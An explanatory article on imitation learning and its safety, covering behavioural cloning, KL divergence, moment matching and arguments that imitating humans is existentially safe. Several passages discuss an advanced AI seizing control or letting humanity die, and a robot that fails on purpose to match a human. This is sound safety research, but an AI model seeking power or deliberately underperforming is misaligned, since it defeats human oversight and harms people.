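# Which features of human behaviour matter for safety in imitation learning

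## Imitation learning and the question of what to copy

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act from records of another agent acting. That agent is usually a person, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the field to include any proficient agent, such as a computer program that solves a task well but too slowly for everyday use. Engineers use imitation learning when the right behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to specify as rules or a numerical score, and driving is a standard example.

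Suppose a car records everything its driver does on the way to work. She keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, stops at red lights, and taps the steering wheel while she waits. Each moment of the recording pairs a situation s (the road, the lights, her speed) with an action a (what her hands and feet do). Such a record is a demonstration, a word Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use only for records that include the actions. Video from a car behind her would show only how one situation followed another, so a learner would have to infer what she did with the pedals and steering wheel.

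A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The driver's habits amount to a policy. Training is meant to give the resulting system, called the imitator, a policy close to hers.

### How an imitator learns

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe four steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a model with adjustable parameters (such as a neural network), choosing a loss function that measures the gap between the model's action and the expert's, and adjusting the parameters to minimise the loss.

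A common loss is the log loss, −log π(a | s), where a is what the person did. If the driver brakes at a red light and the imitator gave braking a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Often there is no single right answer to predict. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the example of a car at a crossroads, where an imitator learns only that the expert turned right this time, and never that the expert had an 80% chance of turning right and a 20% chance of turning left. Those frequencies emerge only over many approaches. The standard measure of how far the imitator's probabilities q are from the driver's probabilities p is the KL divergence:

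KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also has a simple relation to the log loss:

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the driver is, and no imitator can reduce it. At the crossroads it is 0.50. An imitator that gives each turn an even chance has an average loss of 0.69, and the difference of 0.19 is its KL divergence from the driver. Minimising the log loss therefore means reducing the KL divergence to zero, which happens only when the imitator matches the driver in everything recorded as part of the action.

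Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to find a reward, a numerical score for what happens, that would explain the expert's behaviour. It then looks for a policy that collects as much of that reward as possible, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with a reward it is given. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast with cloning as one between how an expert solves a task and why. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot has to cross a city quickly. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a particular junction because the expert did, which is little help at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to new streets.

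Inferring a reward from behaviour is ambiguous because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. Practical methods therefore have to add a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. The method also assumes that people are optimising a reward. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this assumption is doubtful because people are "often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral".

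### Why imitation appeals as a route to safety

In the same agenda, Taylor and colleagues explain why anyone worried about advanced AI should want an imitator. Writing a safe general-purpose objective by hand seemed impossibly difficult to them. If a powerful system is asked for a cure for Parkinson's disease, a plan that scores well on the stated goal might also wreck the biosphere with robotic laboratories. So they considered the objective "do what a trusted human would have done", with the human given some time to think. If the system meets that objective, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted person had had the system's capabilities. This rules out many bad outcomes without anyone having to list them.

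They credit the argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2015 essay is preserved on Arbital as *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. In the scheme he proposed, no part of the training selects actions for their effects on the world. All the optimisation for outcomes happens in the human's own decisions, and the human is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, extend this reasoning to human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, but an advanced imitator should be a good one. Cohen and Hutter (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a related formal result for an imitator that starts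 out knowing nothing and can consult the demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, their theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting instead. The consultations also rapidly become rarer.

The informal argument has a weakness, though, because no demonstration shows what a person does after suddenly acquiring the power to dominate everyone else. What a human "would do" in that position is a guess, and not an obviously reassuring one. Taylor and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness, since it compares the system with a trusted person who has the system's capabilities, and nobody has ever observed such a person. Imitating ordinary people may never confer that kind of power, which would be a good reason for optimism, but a different one from the reason Cohen and Hutter give.

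A more ordinary worry is that the system will copy human behaviour imperfectly. A driving system trained on human demonstrations makes small errors, which carry it into situations the demonstrations rarely covered, where it makes larger ones. Roboticists call this covariate shift. Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that when a system cannot exactly meet its objective, the outcome depends on how it approximates that objective. Every real imitator is in this position, so safety depends a good deal on which parts of human behaviour it gets wrong.

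The question also applies to language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive "base policy", learned by imitation, through a penalty on KL divergence. The paper shows that this constraint can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor, so staying close to a model of human behaviour does not guarantee staying close to human behaviour.

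### The problem as Jessica Taylor put it

Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the 2016 agenda, had described the difficulty that March in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016). She noted that a system trained to imitate a human will try to imitate all aspects of the human's behaviour, which is inefficient because its builders usually care more about some aspects than others. She sketched scoring rules that would favour the aspects that matter, but questioned whether they would be safe, since a machine that does a task differently from a human may be doing it dangerously.

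Log loss can penalise a harmless difference more than a dangerous one. Suppose the driver always brakes at red lights and taps the wheel during 80% of her waits. One imitator copies the tapping perfectly but fails to brake at one red light in a hundred. Its KL divergence from her at red lights is about 0.01. Another always brakes but taps during only half of its waits, which gives a divergence of 0.19, the same as for the even guess at the crossroads. By this standard measure, the second imitator is about nineteen times worse than the first.

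Log loss heavily penalizes large errors about things the driver always does, such as giving braking almost no probability. But it has no term for harm, so a small error about something vital can easily add less to the loss than a moderate error about a fidget.

### "What to imitate?" in robotics

Roboticists had faced the question of what to copy years earlier, for practical reasons that had little to do with preventing catastrophe. A robot's body differs from a person's, so the robot usually can't copy the person's behaviour exactly, and someone has to decide which parts to keep.

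*Learning How to Do Things with Imitation* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2000) compares imitating a dance instructor with imitating someone painting a wall. Most dance judges would call it a poor imitation if the learner only reached the spot on the floor where the instructor finished, because the path and the order of the steps are the dance. When painting a wall, the order of the strokes and the width of the brush don't matter, provided that paint covers the wall. An imitator who copies the painter's hand movements exactly but stands too far away for the brush to touch the wall achieves nothing. One who covers the whole wall but leaves paint stains on the floor has still spoiled the job.

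They then built a small chess world to test the effects of such choices. A queen makes a sequence of horizontal and vertical moves, and other pieces try to imitate her under their own rules of movement. The experimenters varied whether the imitators had to match only the final square, the end of each move, or every square along the way. They also varied how the imitators measured distance on the board. A rook that had to match only the final square skipped parts of the route that it followed when the end of each move counted. When distance was the sum of the horizontal and vertical steps, the king stayed on a trail much like the queen's. When distance was the larger of the two, it strayed from her trail but still reached every required square. The distance measure thus determined how closely the king followed the trail, although nobody had decided that the trail was unimportant.

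By 2008 the field had a standard list of questions, which Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008) give in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*: what to imitate, how, when and whom. For the "what", they describe a metric of imitation, a set of weights for how much it matters to reproduce each component of a skill. They also warn that the choice of variables for recording a movement partly determines what is imitated. If the driver's car has no sensor for her fingers, the training data won't include her tapping. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2007), in *What to imitate?*, count what to imitate among the "big five" problems in the study of social learning, for animals as well as machines.

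In a textbook dated October 2026, Gammelli and colleagues still call it a central challenge to identify which aspects of an expert's behaviour are relevant. They write that expert demonstrations often contain a lot of information unrelated to the task.

### Four kinds of feature

A feature of behaviour is any measurable property of what someone does. It can be relevant only to getting the job done, only to avoiding harm, to both, or to neither. The table gives an example of each case for the driver and for a pharmacist who answers a written question about a painkiller.

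| The feature matters for | Driver | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | Taking the quicker of two equally safe roads | Answering in the customer's language |
| Safety only | Keeping a safe distance | Adding a warning about alcohol |
| Both | Keeping the car on the road | Giving the correct dose |
| Neither | Tapping the wheel | Opening with "Hi" or "Hello" |

Stopping at red lights and keeping a safe distance both slow the driver's trip, if anything, so training that rewarded only quick arrivals would tend to gradually remove these habits. The warning about alcohol is similar, since the customer did not ask for it.

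A feature of behaviour is irrelevant if changing it would affect neither task performance nor safety. This can be hard to check, partly because relevance depends on the purpose of the behaviour. The order of movements is essential to a dancer, for example, but irrelevant to a painter. Features that matter for safety can also seem irrelevant most of the time. A driver's following distance matters when the car in front brakes hard, but recordings of a hundred ordinary mornings might include no occasion when it made a difference whether she kept two car lengths or five.

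### What to reproduce and what to respond to

The examples so far have mostly concerned features of the action, such as braking, tapping or the gap the driver leaves. Gammelli and colleagues make the wider point that some of the control signals and some of the *sensor measurements* in a demonstration are unnecessary for the task. The colour of the traffic light, the song on the radio and the advertisement at the bus stop are all features of the situation, but an imitator should respond only to the light. It therefore has to select which features of the situation to respond to, separately from which features of the action to copy.

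Let g(a) be the features of the action a that the imitator has to reproduce, and f(s) the features of the situation s that it can respond to. Selective imitation means matching the driver's probabilities for g(a) given f(s), rather than her probabilities for the full action given the full situation.

Leaving the tapping out of g(a) does no harm if the tapping is irrelevant, but leaving the colour of the light out of f(s) can make the imitator run red lights. Suppose the light is red on 30% of the driver's approaches, and she brakes only on those. If the imitator's other inputs don't reveal the colour, it minimises log loss by braking with probability 30% on each approach, so it will run 70% of the red lights.

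Including too much in f(s) also causes problems. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that identified types of bug on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The classifier used the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied from day to day, and the laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days.

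An imitation driver could go wrong in the same way. At most red lights on a busy commute, there is already a car in front with its brake lights on. An imitator that responded to those brake lights and ignored the traffic light would reproduce nearly every stop in the recording and have a low log loss. But it would fail to stop when it was the first car to reach a red light. Scoring it only on braking, and not on tapping, would not fix this, because the recorded braking was correct and the imitator had learned the wrong cue for it.

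## What it costs to copy everything

The chain rule of probability shows how much of an imitator's log loss comes from each part of the recorded action. Split the action a into a relevant feature r and everything else, n. The probability of the whole action is the probability of r times the probability of n once r is known, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

−log π(a | s) = −log π(r | s) − log π(n | r, s)

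The first term is the loss on the relevant feature, and the second is the loss on the rest of the behaviour given that feature. KL divergence splits the same way.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacist whether it is safe to take a painkiller with another medicine. She answers yes or no and adds a short note. With base-2 logarithms the loss comes out in bits, where one bit is the loss on an even guess between two options. Say that the wording of the note costs the imitator 100 bits on average. It predicts her yes or no with 90% accuracy, and it is calibrated, meaning that it gives its favoured answer a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time. Its average loss on the decision is then

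−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

At 99% accuracy, the same calculation gives 0.08 bits. The improvement cuts wrong answers from one in ten to one in a hundred and saves about 0.39 bits. Predicting the wording 0.4% better saves the same amount. An imitator that had treated "Hi" and "Hello" as equally likely could save that much just by learning that she opens with "Hello" 85% of the time.

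This would not matter with unlimited capacity and data, because the imitator could reduce both terms as far as the pharmacist's own unpredictability allows. It matters when the imitator has to give up some accuracy on one term to improve the other. Training then favours whichever improvement saves more bits, and that can easily be better prediction of the greeting.

### A robot that can only stack slowly

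Christiano gives an example in which the imitator's limits are physical. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds on 95% of her attempts, and on the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot imitating her needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does. By several natural standards, the robot imitates her "best" by failing every time. That maximises the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimises the KL divergence between them, and makes them hardest to tell apart.

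If p is the distribution of the person's behaviour and q is the robot's, KL(p‖q) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person often stacks quickly and the robot never can. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how surprising the robot's behaviour would be if it came from the person. It is also infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does.

To get finite numbers, we can give the person a 0.1% chance of stacking slowly and lower her chance of fast success by the same amount. If we count only the things the robot can do, she then fails fifty times as often as she succeeds. The closest match keeps that ratio, so the robot fails about 98% of the time (50 times in 51). The usual direction gives the same answer if the robot's model assigns fast stacking a tiny fixed probability, because the loss on her fast successes is then constant.

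The chain rule shows where the divergence KL(q‖p) comes from, in bits:

| Robot | From success or failure | From speed, given the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 98% of the time | 4.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

People would prefer the second robot, but its behaviour diverges from the person's more than twice as much as the first robot's does. All of that divergence comes from speed, so the second robot would match the person perfectly on a score that measured only success.

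This assumes that speed doesn't matter, but it might if the robot's arm were blocking a doorway. Matching the 95% also means copying her failures, so a robot capable of stacking every time would have to drop some blocks on purpose. Christiano thought the sensible response was to go back to maximising something, such as the outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. He was still interested in fixing direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

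### When no available model fits the demonstrator

Statisticians call a set of models misspecified when it doesn't contain the process that produced the data. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives ordinary causes of misspecification besides the differences between human and robot bodies. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver reads at a junction, and even two robots of the same make differ once their parts wear. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the resulting error.

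Since the learner has to make some mistakes, it needs to know which ones are most harmful. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it can find out only by acting in the environment. Practising from the expert's positions may not help much, because the learner may be unable to reach them. A humanoid might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. In their experiments on simulated control and locomotion, learners did better when they also practised from situations they could reach themselves. But *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) proves that, in environments with a certain linear structure, a learner can come arbitrarily close to the expert's performance from recordings alone, even if none of the policies available to it matches the expert's.

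For behavioural cloning, the damage can grow with the length of the task. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences of H actions. Its results cover language models, since predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is behavioural cloning in which the situation is the text so far. It compares whole sequences using the squared Hellinger distance, a measure like KL divergence but with a fixed maximum. If one of the available models fits the demonstrator exactly, the distance shrinks with more data at a rate that doesn't depend on H. If none does, minimising log loss can select a model whose distance from the demonstrator is on the order of ε²H, even when another available model is within ε². If ε² is 0.0001 and H is 1,000, the selected model's distance is roughly 0.1.

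Every method that adds up a separate loss for each step faces a similar barrier. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that avoids it by comparing whole sequences, but this takes an impractical amount of computation. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to matching that method, even for a simple family of models. The proof of the general barrier uses a case in which the best available model is already extremely close to the demonstrator, so it is unclear how often practical systems run into that barrier.

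The same paper contains a good argument for copying everything. Across all possible ways of scoring a sequence between 0 and 1, the largest amount by which the imitator's average score can fall short of the demonstrator's equals the total variation distance between them, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. So matching the whole distribution protects quality under every possible view of what matters, including views nobody has thought of yet. Covering every view also makes this approach resource-intensive.

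A learner that can narrow down what counts as a good answer needs much less data than one that copies everything. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider questions with many right answers, such as a mathematics problem whose correct solutions differ in approach, word choice, spacing and punctuation. Their learner starts with a list of candidate rules for correctness, one of which is true. For each question, it gives the answer with the most weighted votes from those rules, then sees a correct demonstration. It discards every rule that rejects the demonstration, and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer. With a million rules, it makes at most about twenty mistakes (the base-2 logarithm of a million), however the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers.

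Minimising log loss in this setting can produce an imitator that is almost always wrong. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers, a false rule accepts 100, and the demonstrator always gives the only answer that both rules accept. The imitator has just two models to choose from, one for each rule, and each model picks uniformly from the answers its rule accepts. The false model gives each demonstration a probability of 1/100, against 1/101 for the true one, so it has the lower log loss, and more demonstrations widen the gap. The imitator therefore chooses the false model and is right 1% of the time. Joshi and colleagues prove that its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero in cases like this. Their own learner would give the shared answer, since both rules accept it.

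The guarantee covers only what the candidate rules assess. If all the rules concern whether the pharmacist's dose is correct, the learner can drop her warning about alcohol without making a mistake under those rules.

Language-model developers often meet a milder version of the problem in distillation, where they train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared large and small teachers. A student with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 6.6 points higher on average with the large teacher than with the small one. A student from the same family with 3 billion parameters gained only 0.3 points, and some small students did better with a small teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) later found that the problem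 does not always occur, and that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh it.

### The argument over wasted effort

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued online with Michael Cohen, Hutter's co-author, about whether irrelevant detail would make human imitation uncompetitive. Dai pointed out that an AI pursuing a goal can model people only in as much detail as the goal requires. A predictor of human actions has to model them in full detail whatever its eventual use, because nobody knows which parts of a person it could safely model more coarsely. It would waste effort modelling errors caused by quirks of physiology, or which images trigger someone's memories. Dai feared that a dangerous goal-seeking system could therefore arrive before an imitator that was both safe and capable enough to help prevent it.

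Cohen replied that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations they will face, whereas a planner has to model the world under many possible plans. He also expected the imitator's errors to be harmless. The task and the human approach to it determine most of what someone does at work, so an imitator with a fixed amount of inaccuracy will mostly get quirks wrong. A goal-seeking AI would also have to model any bias strong enough to show up throughout a routine task. He granted that Dai's effect probably existed but thought it was small.

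Cohen's argument is plausible for anything a person does constantly for the sake of the task. Learning a rule that explains thousands of the pharmacist's answers saves bits on every one of them, while learning an odd turn of phrase saves a few bits occasionally. The argument is weaker for safety habits that people rarely need. The block-stacking robot is also a difficult case for it, because the robot makes errors in the task itself. Cohen accepted that an imitator could fail in that way if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction poorly, but he expected it to learn every human behaviour it could.

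A result about language models partly supports him. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence over whole responses grew in proportion to their length. Yet at every length they tested, the models gave good responses enough probability that someone who sampled several could expect to find one. Most of the divergence therefore did little to stop the models from producing good answers. KL divergence also kept improving during training while this "coverage" of good responses sometimes got worse, which made KL divergence an unreliable guide to usefulness.

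Coverage is a weak standard for safety, however. A model imitating a pharmacist might give the right dose in one answer out of ten and a dangerous dose in the rest. It still has good coverage if someone can draw a few dozen answers and reliably pick the best, but a customer who reads only the first answer will probably get a dangerous dose. The theory also assumes that one of the available models fits the data exactly.

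### Junk text and stored facts

No one seems to have measured directly how much capacity an imitator uses to copy human quirks. The closest experiments concern facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style language models on invented biographies so they could estimate how many bits of fact each model stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

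In one experiment, useful biographies made up an eighth of a language model's training text. The rest was junk text about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that each person appeared less than once on average and the model learned almost nothing about them. Training ran eight times as long as it did without the junk, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Even so, the model stored up to 20 times less useful information than one trained without junk. More training reduced the loss, but a model trained on each useful fact 1,000 times amid junk still stored 1.3 times less than one trained on each fact 100 times without it.

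When the junk data described only 1,000 people in endless variations, it did no harm. This suggests that a regular habit, such as always opening with "Hello", puts very little burden on an imitator, and that the burden comes from details that keep varying without a pattern it can learn.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compared this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, so that a model could learn, without being told, that the source is worth learning from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tried this with real web addresses and reported training up to 33% faster. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial grammars, that models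 trained with such labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt alone.

These labels apply to whole documents. The pharmacist's greeting and the dose she states are in the same message, so training on one without the other would require selecting individual tokens.

Later work found that the loss of useful facts can be abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with real web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing.

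A language model trained on a mix of web text and biographies is like someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, so it minimizes total loss by using each unit of capacity where that reduces loss the most. As long as web text offers the larger reduction per unit, the model gives the biographies no capacity, even if it has room for all of them. In one experiment, removing almost half of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, because each remaining biography then appeared more often.

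If habits behave like these facts, Cohen was right that the errors fall on whatever contributes little to the loss, but this need not be the quirks. The pharmacist greets every customer, but she may warn about a particular drug interaction only once in several thousand messages. The imitator would learn the greeting and could miss the warning completely. This extrapolates from facts to habits, although Gu and colleagues found the same abrupt threshold when they taught models a procedure, calculating the slope of a line.

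### Whether larger models remove the cost

Larger models can learn rarer facts, but a model of any size will still miss some because they are too rare. Gu and colleagues predicted that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact would fall as a power of model size, and their experiments gave an exponent of about 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times larger learns facts that are about fourteen times rarer. Three families of openly released models showed the same general trend when tested with questions about more and less popular Wikipedia subjects.

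Better training methods have not much reduced the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though by one estimate general capability per parameter had been doubling every three and a half months. The proposed explanation is that better methods can fit a skill such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but a model has to store an obscure fact, such as a founding year, outright.

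Many personal quirks, like founding years, can't be inferred from other facts. For example, nothing else about a pharmacist implies that she prefers "Hello" as a greeting. If this is right, copying people's abilities should keep getting easier, but copying their individual quirks should not.

Copying one person's habits would take up very little of a large model's capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. If one person's habits took a million bits to describe, they would fill about 280,000 parameters, a negligible share of a trillion-parameter model. The habits of a million people, with no overlap between them, would fill 280 billion. A language model trained on the web is in roughly the second situation, although people's habits overlap a great deal.

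Some limits don't depend on the size of the model. A larger network won't speed up the block-stacking robot's arm or let a car detect gestures that its cameras miss.

### When irrelevant detail teaches something useful

Some behaviour that serves no particular task is still worth imitating. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) recorded people remotely controlling a simulated robot to play with whatever objects they liked, with no assigned task. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of one or two seconds and treated the final image of each as the player's goal. Annotators wrote instructions for less than 1% of the data. The robot learned most of its perception and control from the unlabelled play, and it followed written instructions better than imitators trained on conventional task demonstrations. Treating the final images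 as goals probably explains much of this result, because it turned aimless movement into demonstrations of how to reach a goal.

There is also a mathematical reason to keep details that seem irrelevant. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner has to store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even though most of it is irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) connects this to rare cases, where a learner may have only one relevant example. One example is often not enough to determine which details will matter next time.

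An imitation driver's recordings may include only one child running into the road. The human driver may have braked when she saw the child, or a moment earlier, when a ball rolled out between two parked cars. An imitator that had already discarded the ball as irrelevant could not learn the earlier reaction.

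## Scoring an imitation on chosen features

In the simplest scheme that jessicat proposes, a person answers a question by writing down a number. A model reads the question and outputs a Gaussian (a bell curve), which has two adjustable parameters, its centre and its width. Training adjusts the model until its curves give high probability to the numbers the person wrote. The imitator then answers by drawing a number at random from the curve. The score is ordinary log loss, and the best-scoring curve has the same mean and variance (average squared distance from the mean) as the person's answers. The imitator matches only these two features because the model is too simple to represent any others.

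Suppose a customer asks the pharmacist how much of a painkiller he can take in a day, and the safe limit is 4,000 milligrams. Half the time she says 3,000 to be cautious, and the other half she says 4,000. Her answers have a mean of 3,500 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 500. The Gaussian imitator loses her habit of giving round numbers, which is harmless. But about 16% of its answers exceed the safe limit, which hers never do.

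Adding a third feature, the share of answers above the limit, would fix this, but someone would have to think of it first.

### Matching averages

The general method is to choose some features of behaviour, estimate the person's average for each, and sample from a distribution with the same averages. A feature's average over the behaviour a policy produces is called the feature expectation, or moment. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer exceeds the limit, the average is the frequency of "yes".

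Many distributions share the same averages, so the recipe needs a rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. Any other choice would build in a preference that the features don't imply. When the features are the mean and variance of a number, the maximum-entropy distribution is the Gaussian. For a path ζ through a road network, with feature totals f(ζ) such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, it is

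P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

where θ holds a weight for each feature and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The weighted sum θ · f(ζ) acts as a reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

Ziebart and colleagues find the weights by maximising the probability of the recorded paths. The slope of the log probability with respect to each weight is the person's average for that feature minus the model's average. At the best weights every slope is zero, so the model's averages all match the person's. As with the Gaussian, minimising log loss within a restricted family of models is the same as matching moments.

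The researchers tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They described each route with 22 features, which recorded the miles on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. On average, 79% of the distance driven lay on the model's most likely route. The figure was 72% for a model that chose the fastest route, and 75% and about 77% for two rival methods of inverse reinforcement learning. So 22 averages capture a good deal about how taxi drivers choose streets, although travel time alone predicted most of it.

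One of those rival models assigned probabilities to individual turns instead of whole paths, so a route's probability depended on where the forks were. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The turn-by-turn model splits its probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. From B to A, the forks come in different places, so the percentages change. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

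Maximum entropy has a drawback for safety because it makes behaviour outside the feature list as random as possible. If the list for an imitation driver includes braking but not the horn, and the only options are to sound the horn or not, the maximum-entropy imitator honks at half of all red lights. Ziebart and colleagues restricted their model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, mainly to speed up computation, which also limited how many circular routes it included. Its routes were therefore sensible partly because of that restriction, not just because of the 22 features.

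The default can be made less arbitrary. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) describes maximum-entropy imitation as finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from a uniform default, subject to matching the features. The same mathematics works with any default policy. If the default is q₀, the solution is proportional to q₀ times exp(θ · f). With a rough behavioural clone as the default, horn use would stay about as rare as it is in the clone, while the listed features would move to match the driver's averages.

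### Why averages can be enough

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that, under one assumption, matching an expert's averages on a list of features is enough to perform as well as the expert. They used driving as an example. Both could drive, and could list what they cared about when driving: a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. But neither felt able to say how much weight each item should have relative to the others.

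They assumed that the reward in situation s is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. The feature expectations of a policy π are then

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected total reward of the policy is simply w · μ(π). Writing μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, the difference between the expert's reward and the imitator's is

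|w · μ_E − w · μ(π)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the dot product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w is at most 1. If the imitator's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its total reward is also within ε of the expert's for any such weights. If the imitator tailgates and arrives late about as often as the driver, it doesn't have to work out how much she minds one compared with the other.

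Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for such a policy:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and estimate its feature expectations by running it.
2. Find the weights, within the permitted size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Estimate the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

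If the first policy tailgates, step 2 will produce weights that penalise tailgating, and step 4 might then produce a policy that crawls a hundred metres behind everyone. The next round of weights will penalise crawling. When the loop stops, no choice of weights makes the expert score clearly higher than every policy in the collection.

An engineer can then look through the policies and pick one, or the system can choose one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the overall averages within ε of the expert's.

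A mixture of policies can match a driver's average behaviour and still be more dangerous. Suppose the driver always keeps a gap of three car lengths, while the mixture keeps one length on half of its trips and five on the other half. Both have the same average gap. Under the guarantee they are equally good, which is correct if the reward rises linearly with the gap. But a gap of one length at motorway speed is much more dangerous than a linear reward implies. Adding the share of time spent at each distance to the list of features solves this particular problem, because the mixture then no longer matches the driver.

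Finer lists of features require more data. The number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient grows slightly faster than the number of features, but doesn't depend on the number of possible situations. They tested their method in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of which only a few carried a reward. It approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simpler kinds of imitation, and needed fewer still when they told it which regions mattered. Including an irrelevant feature therefore increases the number of demonstrations needed but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, which can fail if the list omits a feature that the reward depends on.

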